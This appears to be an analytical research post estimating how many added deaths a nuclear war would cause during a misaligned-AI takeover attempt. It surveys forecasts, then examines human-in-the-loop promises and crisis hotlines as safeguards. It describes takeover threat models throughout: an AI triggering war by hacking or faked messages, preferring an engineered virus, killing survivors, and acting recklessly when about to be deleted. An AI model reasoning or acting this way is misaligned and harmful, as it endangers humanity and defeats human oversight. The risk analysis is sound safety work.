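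The AI might not be able to interfere for long, because it would need electricity and chips, and a large nuclear war would destroy much of both. It might also need human workers to repair its machines, which would give it some reason to let them eat. These are guesses about the aims and abilities of a system that doesn't exist, and they are too weak to justify adjusting an estimated death toll by any particular amount.

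### Could nuclear war kill everyone?

Some experts have said that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and now sits on the UN panel, told reporters at its first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The published research does not support that claim if he meant it literally. Even in the Rutgers team's worst case, about 1.4 billion of 6.7 billion people still have food after two years, many of them in the southern hemisphere, far from the likely targets.

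In a later RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon asked whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it with nuclear weapons. This is a much harder test of human survival than a war that states start unintentionally. They thought extinction very unlikely, even if the AI could use every warhead in the world. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The weapons could not contaminate all the world's farmland, and burning cities would send up less soot than the asteroid impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

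Famine and the collapse of society might still kill all the survivors. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered three disasters in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020). The first kills half of humanity but does not damage buildings or the climate. The second resembles a severe nuclear winter and kills 90 percent, leaving about 800 million people with badly damaged infrastructure. The third kills 99.99 percent, leaving about 800,000 people. She judged extinction exceedingly unlikely in the first disaster, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely even in the third.

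Her reasoning depends partly on survivors living in many separate groups, since humanity would continue if only a few of those groups found food and had children. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thousand groups each had a 1 percent chance of lasting. If their fates were independent, the chance that every group died out would be about 1 in 23,000. They would not be fully independent, because the same cold and the same damaged ozone layer would affect all of them. But conditions in New Zealand, on a Pacific island and in central Canada would differ a great deal, and some people already live by fishing or herding with little outside help.

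Rodriguez's judgments are informed opinions, since nobody has observed a collapse on this scale. They also cover only extinction directly caused by the disaster within decades. A smaller, poorer population might be more vulnerable to a later pandemic or another war, and might take a very long time to recover.

Scattered survivors of a nuclear war would make human extinction less likely, but a hostile AI might look for them. To do that, it would have to survive the war with power, machines and a reason to continue. If humanity then died out, the main cause would be the AI's victory, not nuclear weapons. Nuclear war alone could kill a large share of humanity but, judging by the evidence, is very unlikely to kill everyone.

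## How much would nuclear war add to the expected deaths from a takeover attempt?

Expected deaths are the sum of the deaths in each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A one-in-ten chance of a war that kills 2 billion people counts as 200 million expected deaths, although the real toll would be either 2 billion or zero.

How many deaths a nuclear war would add depends partly on how deadly a takeover would be without nuclear weapons, because an AI that won the struggle might have killed some of the same people anyway. Multiplying the chance of a war by its death toll would therefore overstate the added deaths.

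### How deadly a successful takeover might be

In 2025 notes for Redwood Research that he calls low-effort and very speculative, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, about 50 percent of the people then alive will die in expectation, and that there is a 25 percent chance of human extinction. His figures cover only attempts that succeed, because he defines a takeover as AI ending up with effectively all power. They also include some slow deaths, since he counts extinction within 300 years if the takeover caused it.

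He considers three causes. The largest is industrial expansion, in which the AI builds factories and power plants until the Earth is no longer habitable. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so even a slight wish to do so might be enough. He puts the chance that an AI would have such a wish at about 85 percent, and the chance that something such as competition between AIs would override it at about 20 percent. That gives people roughly a 70 percent chance of protection from this cause.

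The AI might also actively want to kill people, which he considers unlikely. Finally, people could die in the takeover itself because killing them helps the AI win or stay in power. Deaths from a nuclear war during the struggle would fall into this last category.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
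| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, close to his overall figure of 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he thinks about 35 percent of people would die:

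25% + (75% × 35%) = 25% + 26% = 51%

Greenblatt does not show how he gets the 35 percent, but combining his other estimates gives a similar figure. Excluding extinction, they imply that industrial expansion kills about 16 percent of people and the takeover itself about 21 percent. If the two risks are independent, 34 percent of people die from one or the other.

By the same arithmetic, his total would fall from about 50 percent to about 34 percent if nobody died in the takeover itself. Nuclear war could account for part of that 16-percentage-point difference, but he doesn't say how much. Anyone who adds a separate figure for nuclear war to his 50 percent may be counting some deaths twice.

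Greenblatt later gave gloomier estimates in the discussion under the Redwood Research notes. He put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 percent, and the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25 percent. If both figures refer to industrial expansion and his other numbers stay the same, the total rises to 55 to 60 percent. Other commenters thought he was still too optimistic, mainly because they saw no reason to expect an AI to care about people even slightly.

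### An argument about nuclear weapons

Seth Herd, who works on keeping advanced AI under human instruction, thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths from the takeover itself. He wrote that nuclear weapons are a ready-made way to kill most people, and that they threaten humans more than they threaten AI. An AI would need only enough working robots, power sources and factories to rebuild afterwards. It might start a nuclear war by hacking software, or perhaps more easily by faking messages between people.

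Herd expected the temptation to grow if several AIs with different goals were competing. Each would worry that another might strike first, so a risky plan would look better than waiting. He thought the same would be true of obedient AIs serving rival human masters. But he admitted he didn't know enough about robotics or electromagnetic pulses to be sure an AI could recover from such a war.

Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill well under half of humanity, and guessed under 25 percent. He thought the explosions would probably kill fewer than a billion people directly, and saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. Herd was describing a war that an AI starts on purpose, but Greenblatt's estimate applies equally to a war of the same size that states start by mistake.

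The published estimates support Greenblatt on direct deaths, since even the largest war in the Rutgers team's study directly kills 360 million people. His view of the famine is harder to defend, because many more people starve than die in the explosions in every war the team modelled. In the largest war, about 80 percent of humanity has no food after two years.

Greenblatt guessed that a nuclear war would kill at most a quarter of humanity, or about 2 billion people today. Interpolating between the cases in the Rutgers team's table suggests that about 30 Tg of soot would leave that many people without food. Greenblatt's limit therefore holds if a war sends up less soot than that, or if people adapt much better than the team assumes. Rough adjustments to the team's soot figure for a war between the United States and Russia gave between 12 and 58 Tg, so the toll could be above or below the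 limit. A toll of 25 percent is a reasonable middle guess for a large war, but the evidence doesn't support it as an upper limit.

Herd largely conceded the point. He said that an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly matched Greenblatt's view of nuclear winter, and that his own information came from a conversation in about 2017. The GPT-5 answer is weak evidence, because the model was presumably trained on the same disputed research. Herd also suggested that technology developed by advanced AI could reduce the famine if anyone chose to use it. Greenblatt thought it was unclear how such rapid technological change would affect the death toll.

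### Few deaths or nearly everyone

The researcher John Clark Levin disagrees with Greenblatt for a different reason. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and considers outcomes in between unlikely.

Levin's main argument is that humans would fight back. If people saw that an AI's industry was about to make the planet uninhabitable, they would resist desperately and might defeat the AI early. If they failed, the AI would have good reason to exterminate them, because survivors would remain a threat. Levin also argues that armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down while they work, and that deaths can rise very suddenly once they fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals.

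He has a separate argument that a toll of around half of humanity is unlikely. He thinks only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead an AI to kill that many people and no more. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin gives a 29 percent chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that superintelligent AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. The figures add up to 100 percent, so they are not conditional on a takeover. They seem to be conditional only on somebody building a superintelligent AI.

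His fourth figure, 89 percent expected deaths, is conditional on a takeover, and it is the one to compare with Greenblatt's 50 percent. Levin does not show how he calculated it. It works out if a takeover means any outcome in which more than 1 percent of people die, and if the outcomes between 1 and 99 percent kill half of humanity on average:

(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) = 89%

Nuclear war doesn't fit this picture well. Unlike passengers on a crashing airliner, who all hit the ground at the same speed, people in Chile and Chicago would have very different chances of surviving a nuclear war. The death toll would depend on the warheads used, their targets and the soot produced, none of which pushes it towards zero or 100 percent. The Rutgers team's famine estimates run from about 4 to 80 percent of humanity, all within the range to which Levin gives only an 8 percent chance. Someone who accepts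 that 8 percent has to believe either that a large nuclear war is quite unlikely or that the AI would kill the survivors.

His claim that humans would fight back may even be a reason to expect nuclear use, because a government making a last stand against an AI would be under more pressure to use its nuclear weapons than one that had never noticed the threat.

### Would an AI try to avoid nuclear war?

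An AI that depended on human industry would lose a lot in a nuclear war. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and the factories there need materials and machines from several continents. A large nuclear war would destroy much of that supply chain, along with power stations, and kill people who run them. Until the AI had robots that could do all this work, it would struggle to replace failing hardware.

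In the exchange under the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives more general reasons why an AI might avoid mass killing. Human coups tend to kill a small share of a country's people, and the plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. He thinks this partly applies to AI. An AI that was steadily gaining influence would take a needless risk by killing many people early, because the survivors might respond more forcefully. Sparing people could also help it keep human allies for a time.

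Several commenters rejected the comparison with coups. They argued that people who seize a government usually want a population to rule and may fear sanctions if they massacre it, while an AI might have no use for subjects or foreign trade. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth don't need many citizens either, but he conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a human plotter.

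One of the critics argued that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about people launching missiles or building a rival AI, and that it could remove the danger by releasing an engineered virus. If that is right, humanity would be in serious danger, but there would be little reason to expect a nuclear war. A virus would leave chip factories and power lines intact, so an AI that could choose between the two would usually have good reason to prefer the virus.

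Nuclear war might still appeal to an AI in a hurry. If engineers were about to delete it, or a rival AI was about to win, the state of the world's factories in five years would matter little to it. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover and might be more willing to make a deal with people. But this would do little to reduce the danger once an attempt had begun.

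In Payne's nuclear tournament, GPT-5.2 became ruthless when it faced a deadline, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. This is slight evidence of how an AI might act under time pressure, but the models were playing national leaders, and none of them risked losing the computers it ran on.

An AI might also be reckless or confused. Levin observes that when current models defy people, they have often slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. An AI in that state might not consider the loss of its power supply. A slight concern for human life wouldn't offer much protection either. Greenblatt thinks it could be enough to make an AI spare people after it had won, when it would give up almost nothing by doing so, but not while it was still fighting to win.

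Even an AI that badly wanted to avoid nuclear war could help cause one. The surest way to prevent a launch would be to disable the weapons or the communications that carry launch orders. If officers discovered the attempt, they might conclude that a rival state was preparing a first strike. If the AI left those systems alone, governments could still use nuclear weapons against it or each other. The AI would then have to predict what a few frightened leaders would do, and it might be wrong.

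An AI's interests make it less likely to start a nuclear war deliberately than Herd suggested, at least while it still needs human industry. Those interests do much less to prevent a war that governments start.

### How likely is nuclear use during an attempt?

Nobody seems to have published a probability of nuclear use given a takeover attempt. Greenblatt doesn't give one, and Guest's estimate of how much AI raises the risk of nuclear war excludes transformative AI.

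*AI takeoff and nuclear war* doesn't give a probability either, but Cotton-Barratt makes a useful point about uncertainty. Knowing only that very fast AI progress would upset the present balance, he says, someone might think a tenfold rise in the risk of nuclear war as likely as a tenfold fall. These possibilities do not cancel out. With even odds, the average risk would be about five times today's:

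(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 5.05

He was writing about competition between states, and he offered the tenfold changes as an illustration, not a forecast.

Forecasts of nuclear war in general provide a baseline. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked nuclear experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said about 5 percent, and the median superforecaster said about 1 percent.

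Spread evenly over the 21 years, the experts' figure comes to about 0.24 percent a year, or 0.02 percent a month. If a takeover attempt lasted a month and had a 10 percent chance of causing a large nuclear war, the risk of such a war that month would be about 500 times the experts' figure for an ordinary month, and about 2,500 times the superforecasters'.

Most of the risk in any long-range forecast probably comes from a few weeks of severe crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. He may have been far too pessimistic, but even a few percent chance of war during a severe crisis would be hundreds of times the normal risk.

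A takeover attempt might be less likely to lead to nuclear war than the Cuban crisis was, because Washington and Moscow would have a common enemy and might have no quarrel with each other when the attempt began. But they also might not know who was attacking them, and some of their warning systems might have failed, which would raise the risk. A figure of 10 percent could easily be ten times too high. It could also be too low if the AI attacked during a war over Taiwan.

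One of the RAND researchers who studied whether AI could cause human extinction recalls in Scientific American that his team was sceptical of the value of predictions like these for policy. An estimate of expected deaths requires a probability, but it is possible to show how much the estimate depends on it.

### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 10 percent chance of setting off a large nuclear war, which would kill 25 percent of humanity. Suppose also that 30 percent of those people would have died later in the takeover anyway. That would be true, for instance, if the attempt had a 60 percent chance of success and a successful AI would go on to kill half of humanity. The war then adds:

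10% × 25% × (100% − 30%) = 1.75% of humanity

With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is about 140 million expected deaths per takeover attempt. Changing one input at a time gives a wide range of answers.

| Change | Chance of a large war | Share of people killed | Would have died anyway | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 25% | 30% | 140 million |
| War less likely | 1% | 25% | 30% | 14 million |
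| War more likely | 30% | 25% | 30% | 430 million |
| Little soot, or good adaptation | 10% | 5% | 30% | 29 million |
| The Rutgers team's worst famine | 10% | 80% | 30% | 460 million |
| AI certain to win, with Levin's death toll | 10% | 25% | 89% | 23 million |
| No later deaths | 10% | 25% | 0% | 200 million |

Taking the lowest value for every input gives about 450,000 expected deaths, and taking the highest gives almost 2 billion. That range is too wide to quote 140 million as an estimate. The chance of war matters most because it is the input with the least evidence. Climate scientists could narrow the range for the share of people killed, but nobody can test experimentally how often a takeover attempt leads to war.

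The calculation also leaves out smaller nuclear wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. If an attempt had a further 5 percent chance of causing a regional war that killed 10 percent of humanity, and 30 percent of those people would have died anyway, expected deaths would rise by another 0.35 percent of humanity, or about 29 million people. An electromagnetic pulse that left a whole continent without power would add more, but the possible toll is too uncertain to include in the calculation.

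If a takeover attempt succeeds, nuclear war adds relatively little to the expected deaths. Greenblatt's 50 percent would be about 4.1 billion people, and the 140 million added by nuclear war is about 3 percent of that. The uncertainty about whether the AI would bother to keep humans alive is far larger. Greenblatt says moderate disagreements about the death toll shouldn't change what most people do about AI risk. That seems right when comparing successful takeovers, but less convincing for attempts that fail.

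### Attempts that fail

Estimates conditional on a successful takeover leave out most of the nuclear deaths that failed attempts would cause. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt includes failed attempts only if a later one succeeds, so his estimate excludes deaths in worlds where every attempt fails.

A failed takeover attempt could be more likely to cause nuclear war than a successful one. An AI capable enough to win might do so quietly, before any government understood what was happening. A weaker AI might fight for weeks before losing, causing blackouts and false accusations. This comparison is a guess, because governments might be most likely to use nuclear weapons when they were losing.

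Suppose that half of all attempts succeed. The other figures are again invented.

| | Attempt succeeds | Attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large nuclear war | 5% | 15% |
| Share of people killed in the war | 25% | 25% |
| Share of those who would have died anyway | 50% | 2% |
| Added expected deaths, share of humanity | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Added expected deaths | 51 million | 300 million |

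Averaged over successful and failed attempts, nuclear war adds about 180 million expected deaths, about 85 percent of them from failed attempts. Without a nuclear war, a failed attempt in this example kills 2 percent of humanity, or about 160 million people, and the risk of nuclear war almost triples that expected toll. Preventing nuclear escalation would therefore matter a great deal even to someone confident that people would defeat the AI.

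There might also be more than one attempt. Greenblatt notes that if many rogue AIs exist, it becomes more likely that one of them will benefit from mass deaths. More attempts would also make an accidental war more likely. If each attempt had only a 2 percent chance of setting off a large nuclear war, and the chances were independent, five attempts would have a combined chance of nearly 10 percent. But the chances might change after each attempt, because governments that survived one might be better prepared for the next, or more willing to fire.

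### If the war stopped the AI

The calculation so far assumes that a nuclear war wouldn't change the AI's chance of winning. But a war that destroyed the AI's data centres could lower that chance, which would save some of the people the AI would otherwise have killed.

In the main example, the AI has a 60 percent chance of winning and would kill half of humanity if it won, so the expected death toll without a nuclear war is 30 percent. A war that killed 25 percent of people and left the AI's chances unchanged would raise the total to 47.5 percent. If the war cut the AI's chance of winning to 40 percent, the total would be 40 percent, still higher than without a war. The total would fall below 30 percent only if the war made an AI victory very unlikely. If a victorious AI killed 89 percent of people, as Levin estimates, rather than Greenblatt's 50 percent, a much smaller drop in its chance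 of winning would be enough for war to reduce expected deaths. This helps explain why people who expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone are more willing to risk a nuclear war.

This argument works only if the war stops the AI permanently, and there is little reason to expect that. Copies might survive in countries that weren't bombed. In a footnote to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt gives little weight to the idea that a nuclear war might help by halting dangerous AI development. He expects that most technological knowledge would survive, and that the surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger incentives to rush towards powerful AI and take less care.

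## Would human control of launch decisions and crisis hotlines prevent it?

Governments have responded to the spread of AI into nuclear forces mainly by promising that a person will always decide whether to launch. But people would make the fatal decisions anyway on all three routes from a takeover attempt to nuclear war.

### What states have promised

The United States made the first formal commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, one of two former American officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, had suggested such a promise in 2021. He recalls that people at the Defense Department found the idea weird, and that it slipped into the review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. Britain and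 France adopted versions of it later in 2022.

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their governments published the same sentence in separate accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior arms control official, considers the statement a win by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China, but says "I wouldn't call it an agreement". The statement is narrower than the American promise because it covers only the decision, not the work of informing the president. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, told War on the Rocks it was a valuable first step.

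The UN General Assembly went further in December 2025 with Resolution 80/23, which calls for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. According to the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, over concerns that its vague language could restrict military development. These states may have voted against it, abstained, or split between the two.

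### What came out of Shenzhen

The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Before the meeting, Pravda.Ru reported, citing the South China Morning Post, that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control of nuclear decisions.

Their joint declaration contains no such agreement. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, and only the last concerns nuclear weapons. It reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI or set a date for the dialogue.

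The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached a separate understanding that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's official news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

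The United States and China therefore seem to share an intention to keep humans in control, at least of nuclear launches. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal and the semi-automatic Perimeter system, has made none of these promises about AI.

### How a war could start with every promise kept

In the hypothetical case of countries A and B, B may mistake a strike on an AI for the start of a war. Both governments could keep all these promises and still destroy each other, because a human is still in control when a leader orders a strike on an AI or retaliates against the wrong country.

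Promises to keep humans in control of launch decisions do more to guard against false warnings, because human doubt helped keep the false alarms of the Cold War from escalating. They might also restrain a government tempted to automate its retaliation, as some teams were in wargames run by Schneider and colleagues. But rivals could not easily check whether a government had kept its word, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't inspect software.

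The promises also allow AI in the systems that inform the decision. McGuire calls the idea of keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would still give the order, but might have no reason beyond the machine's recommendation to think it was right.

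AI could also encourage people to attack before any warning appears. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop enemy missiles before they take off, and argues that promises to keep humans in the loop don't address this danger. Rhombus Power sells forecasting software to the US Air Force. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 were accurate. Those predictions were not all about nuclear forces, but an error rate of more than one in five would be alarming if a president were deciding whether to attack first. AI may also correct misreadings. Rhombus says its software helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear escalation.

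Engineers could keep analytical AI physically separate from launch systems. One proposal uses "data diodes", devices that let information flow in only one direction, with a human operator at the receiving end. This would make it harder for an AI to send a launch order, but it would not stop false information, because a false radar track would pass through a diode as easily as a real one.

### The new channel for AI incidents

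The United States and China are also setting up a channel for AI incidents, which could stop them from blaming each other for an AI's attack. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day in similar words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). As late as 10 November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The two governments planned another round of AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet.

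In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would sit at each end of a hotline. The second question matters because, in a takeover attempt, the people who most needed the message would be those advising on military alert levels. But Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier led the first round of talks, and officials have prepared the next one through the two countries' trade negotiations. A message to the wrong ministry could sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did.

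A government sending a hotline warning would also have to know what had happened. Washington could not have warned anyone about the agents that attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI recognised them as its own. The recipient might not believe even a prompt warning. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that an AI's intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

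A hotline would be most useful before the damage began. If Washington reported an escaped AI while China's networks were still working, the report would be fairly credible, because a government planning a cyberattack would be unlikely to warn its target to check for intruders. The same message sent after a week of blackouts would sound like an excuse.

### Hotlines an AI could cut or imitate

Washington and Moscow have had a direct link since 1963. It carries written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than a hurried telephone call through interpreters. Since the late 1980s each country has also run a centre that exchanges formal notices about missiles and other military matters.

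A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers part of the danger from a takeover attempt. It requires each country to tell the other immediately about unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Signs that an AI had corrupted a radar network would qualify. Crisis hotlines therefore help mainly with false warnings. An officer could ask whether the missiles on his screen were real, although the other government would probably deny a first strike even if it had launched one.

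The American and Chinese armed forces have less practice at talking in a crisis. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defence officials met on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and the two governments are preparing a memorandum on it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. India and Pakistan have such a habit to build on, since their military commanders used a hotline to arrange a ceasefire in May 2025.

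An AI could cut a hotline by disabling the cables or satellites that carry it, perhaps without knowing what they were for. Governments sometimes stop answering on purpose, so a rival would have to guess whether the line was broken or the other side was choosing not to answer. Regular test messages would quickly show that a link had failed, but not why.

Imitating a leader would be harder on an encrypted text link than on the telephone, because the AI would need the encryption keys as well as a convincing message. No public evidence suggests that any AI could imitate a leader on a nuclear hotline. But the suspicion that one had could do some of the same damage, if it led a president to disbelieve a genuine message from Xi Jinping.

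Governments could prepare for this by exchanging codes in person and agreeing to confirm any important message over a second link. The CATALINK project at the Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Ambassadors could also carry messages by hand, which would be fast enough for a dispute over attribution that lasted several days, but not for a missile warning that left a leader ten minutes to decide.

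### Evidence that both sides could check

Before a crisis, AI companies could give a neutral body cryptographic fingerprints of their models, which are short codes calculated from a model's files. If investigators recovered a copy of a rogue AI, they could compare its fingerprint with the list to find out who had built it, without any company having to reveal its model. This would make misattribution less likely, but it could easily fail, because changing a single number in the AI's files would completely change a simple fingerprint. Even a match would not show whether a government had ordered the attack.

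Rivals have shared warning data before. At the end of 1999, when people feared that old computers would misread the year 2000, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for missile launches. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. The Colorado arrangement is a useful precedent for a takeover attempt in one respect, because both governments expected computers to fail and neither blamed the other. But they knew years in advance when the danger would come. If an AI attacked, officers already working together could compare what they saw, but governments would struggle to set up such a centre once the attack had begun.

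### Warning a rival before a strike

Vermeer thinks the United States would have to convince other countries of its intentions before using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), and a conventional missile aimed at a data centre would raise a similar problem. A 1971 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to notify each other before launching missiles that will fly beyond their own territory in the other's direction, and a 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile. The United States and China have no comparable treaty.

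In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about 30 minutes before it fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile could have carried nuclear warheads, but as far as is known, its launch did not cause a nuclear alarm in Washington.

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, however, and Russia was not asking the United States to accept an attack on American soil. If Washington told Beijing that missiles would hit a Chinese data centre in half an hour, the notice might prevent China from mistaking them for an all-out nuclear strike, but it could also lead China to prepare its own forces to fire. The notice might not reach the people who needed it, as happened with Norway's in 1995, or the AI might intercept it and move before the missiles arrived. If Washington kept the warning short to avoid this, China would have less time to check whether it was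 true.

### More time to decide

Longer decision times would reduce the danger from false warnings. In 1979, NORAD spent eight minutes checking a false alarm, which would have left a president almost no time to decide. A government could give up the option to launch under attack, or make its missiles slower to fire by storing the warheads separately, as China mostly does. Unlike a hotline, a decision to wait could help even if no rival believed in it, because it is meant to prevent a government's own mistake.

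Leaders might still fear that they would be unable to send an order if they waited. Britain's prime minister writes letters to the commanders of its nuclear-armed submarines, who open them only if the British government appears to have been destroyed. An AI can't hack a handwritten letter locked in a safe, but a commander has to work out whether the government still exists, reportedly in part by checking for naval signals and BBC radio. A takeover attempt could silence both, although a careful commander would look for other evidence.

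Countries that had slowed their forces might also speed them up again in a crisis. If India and Pakistan began joining warheads to missiles, each could see the other's preparations as the start of an attack. And extra minutes would do little to prevent a strike on an AI or retaliation against the wrong country, since officials might already have spent days on those decisions.

### Steps that suit any attacker

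The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises looked for responses that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar approach to AI competition. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and preserve leaders' long-term options. Useful preparations against a takeover attempt might include training staff to run power stations by hand and giving radars separate power supplies and data links.

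Such measures would help with all three routes. Working radars could expose a false warning, and a country that still had water and electricity could take longer to find out who had attacked it. Its leaders would also have less reason to try a desperate strike on the AI. The measures would fail if the AI found a weakness that nobody had prepared for. Some would also look threatening if a government waited until the crisis to take them, because a state might suddenly disconnect its military networks and move its leaders into bunkers before starting a war.

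### Plans that could alarm rivals

Governments might reduce the danger of surprise by announcing in advance how they would attack a rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make their escalation ladder common knowledge for a similar reason. But if a government announced a plan to explode nuclear weapons above other countries, or to fire missiles at their data centres, rivals would also learn that it was preparing to do things useful in a first strike.

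American missile defence offers a partial precedent. A review by the first Trump administration treated destroying enemy missiles before launch as part of defence. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this amounted to a first-strike capability, and that Russia and China would not accept that such plans were defensive. Russia soon objected explicitly, according to The New Republic. Grego was writing about missile defence, but her objection applies even more strongly to a plan to strike an AI with HEMP attacks, which would black out a rival's cities.

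Rivals might respond by keeping more of their own missiles ready to launch. That would raise the yearly risk of nuclear war, even if no AI ever attempted a takeover. Keeping the plan secret would avoid this only until it leaked, and an unexplained HEMP attack during a crisis would be even more dangerous.

A government could announce limits on its response to an AI takeover attempt instead of naming targets. It could promise to shut down data centres on its own territory first, and never to use a nuclear weapon against an AI in another nuclear-armed state without that state's consent. Rivals could not enforce these promises, but they would have less reason to put their missiles on alert.
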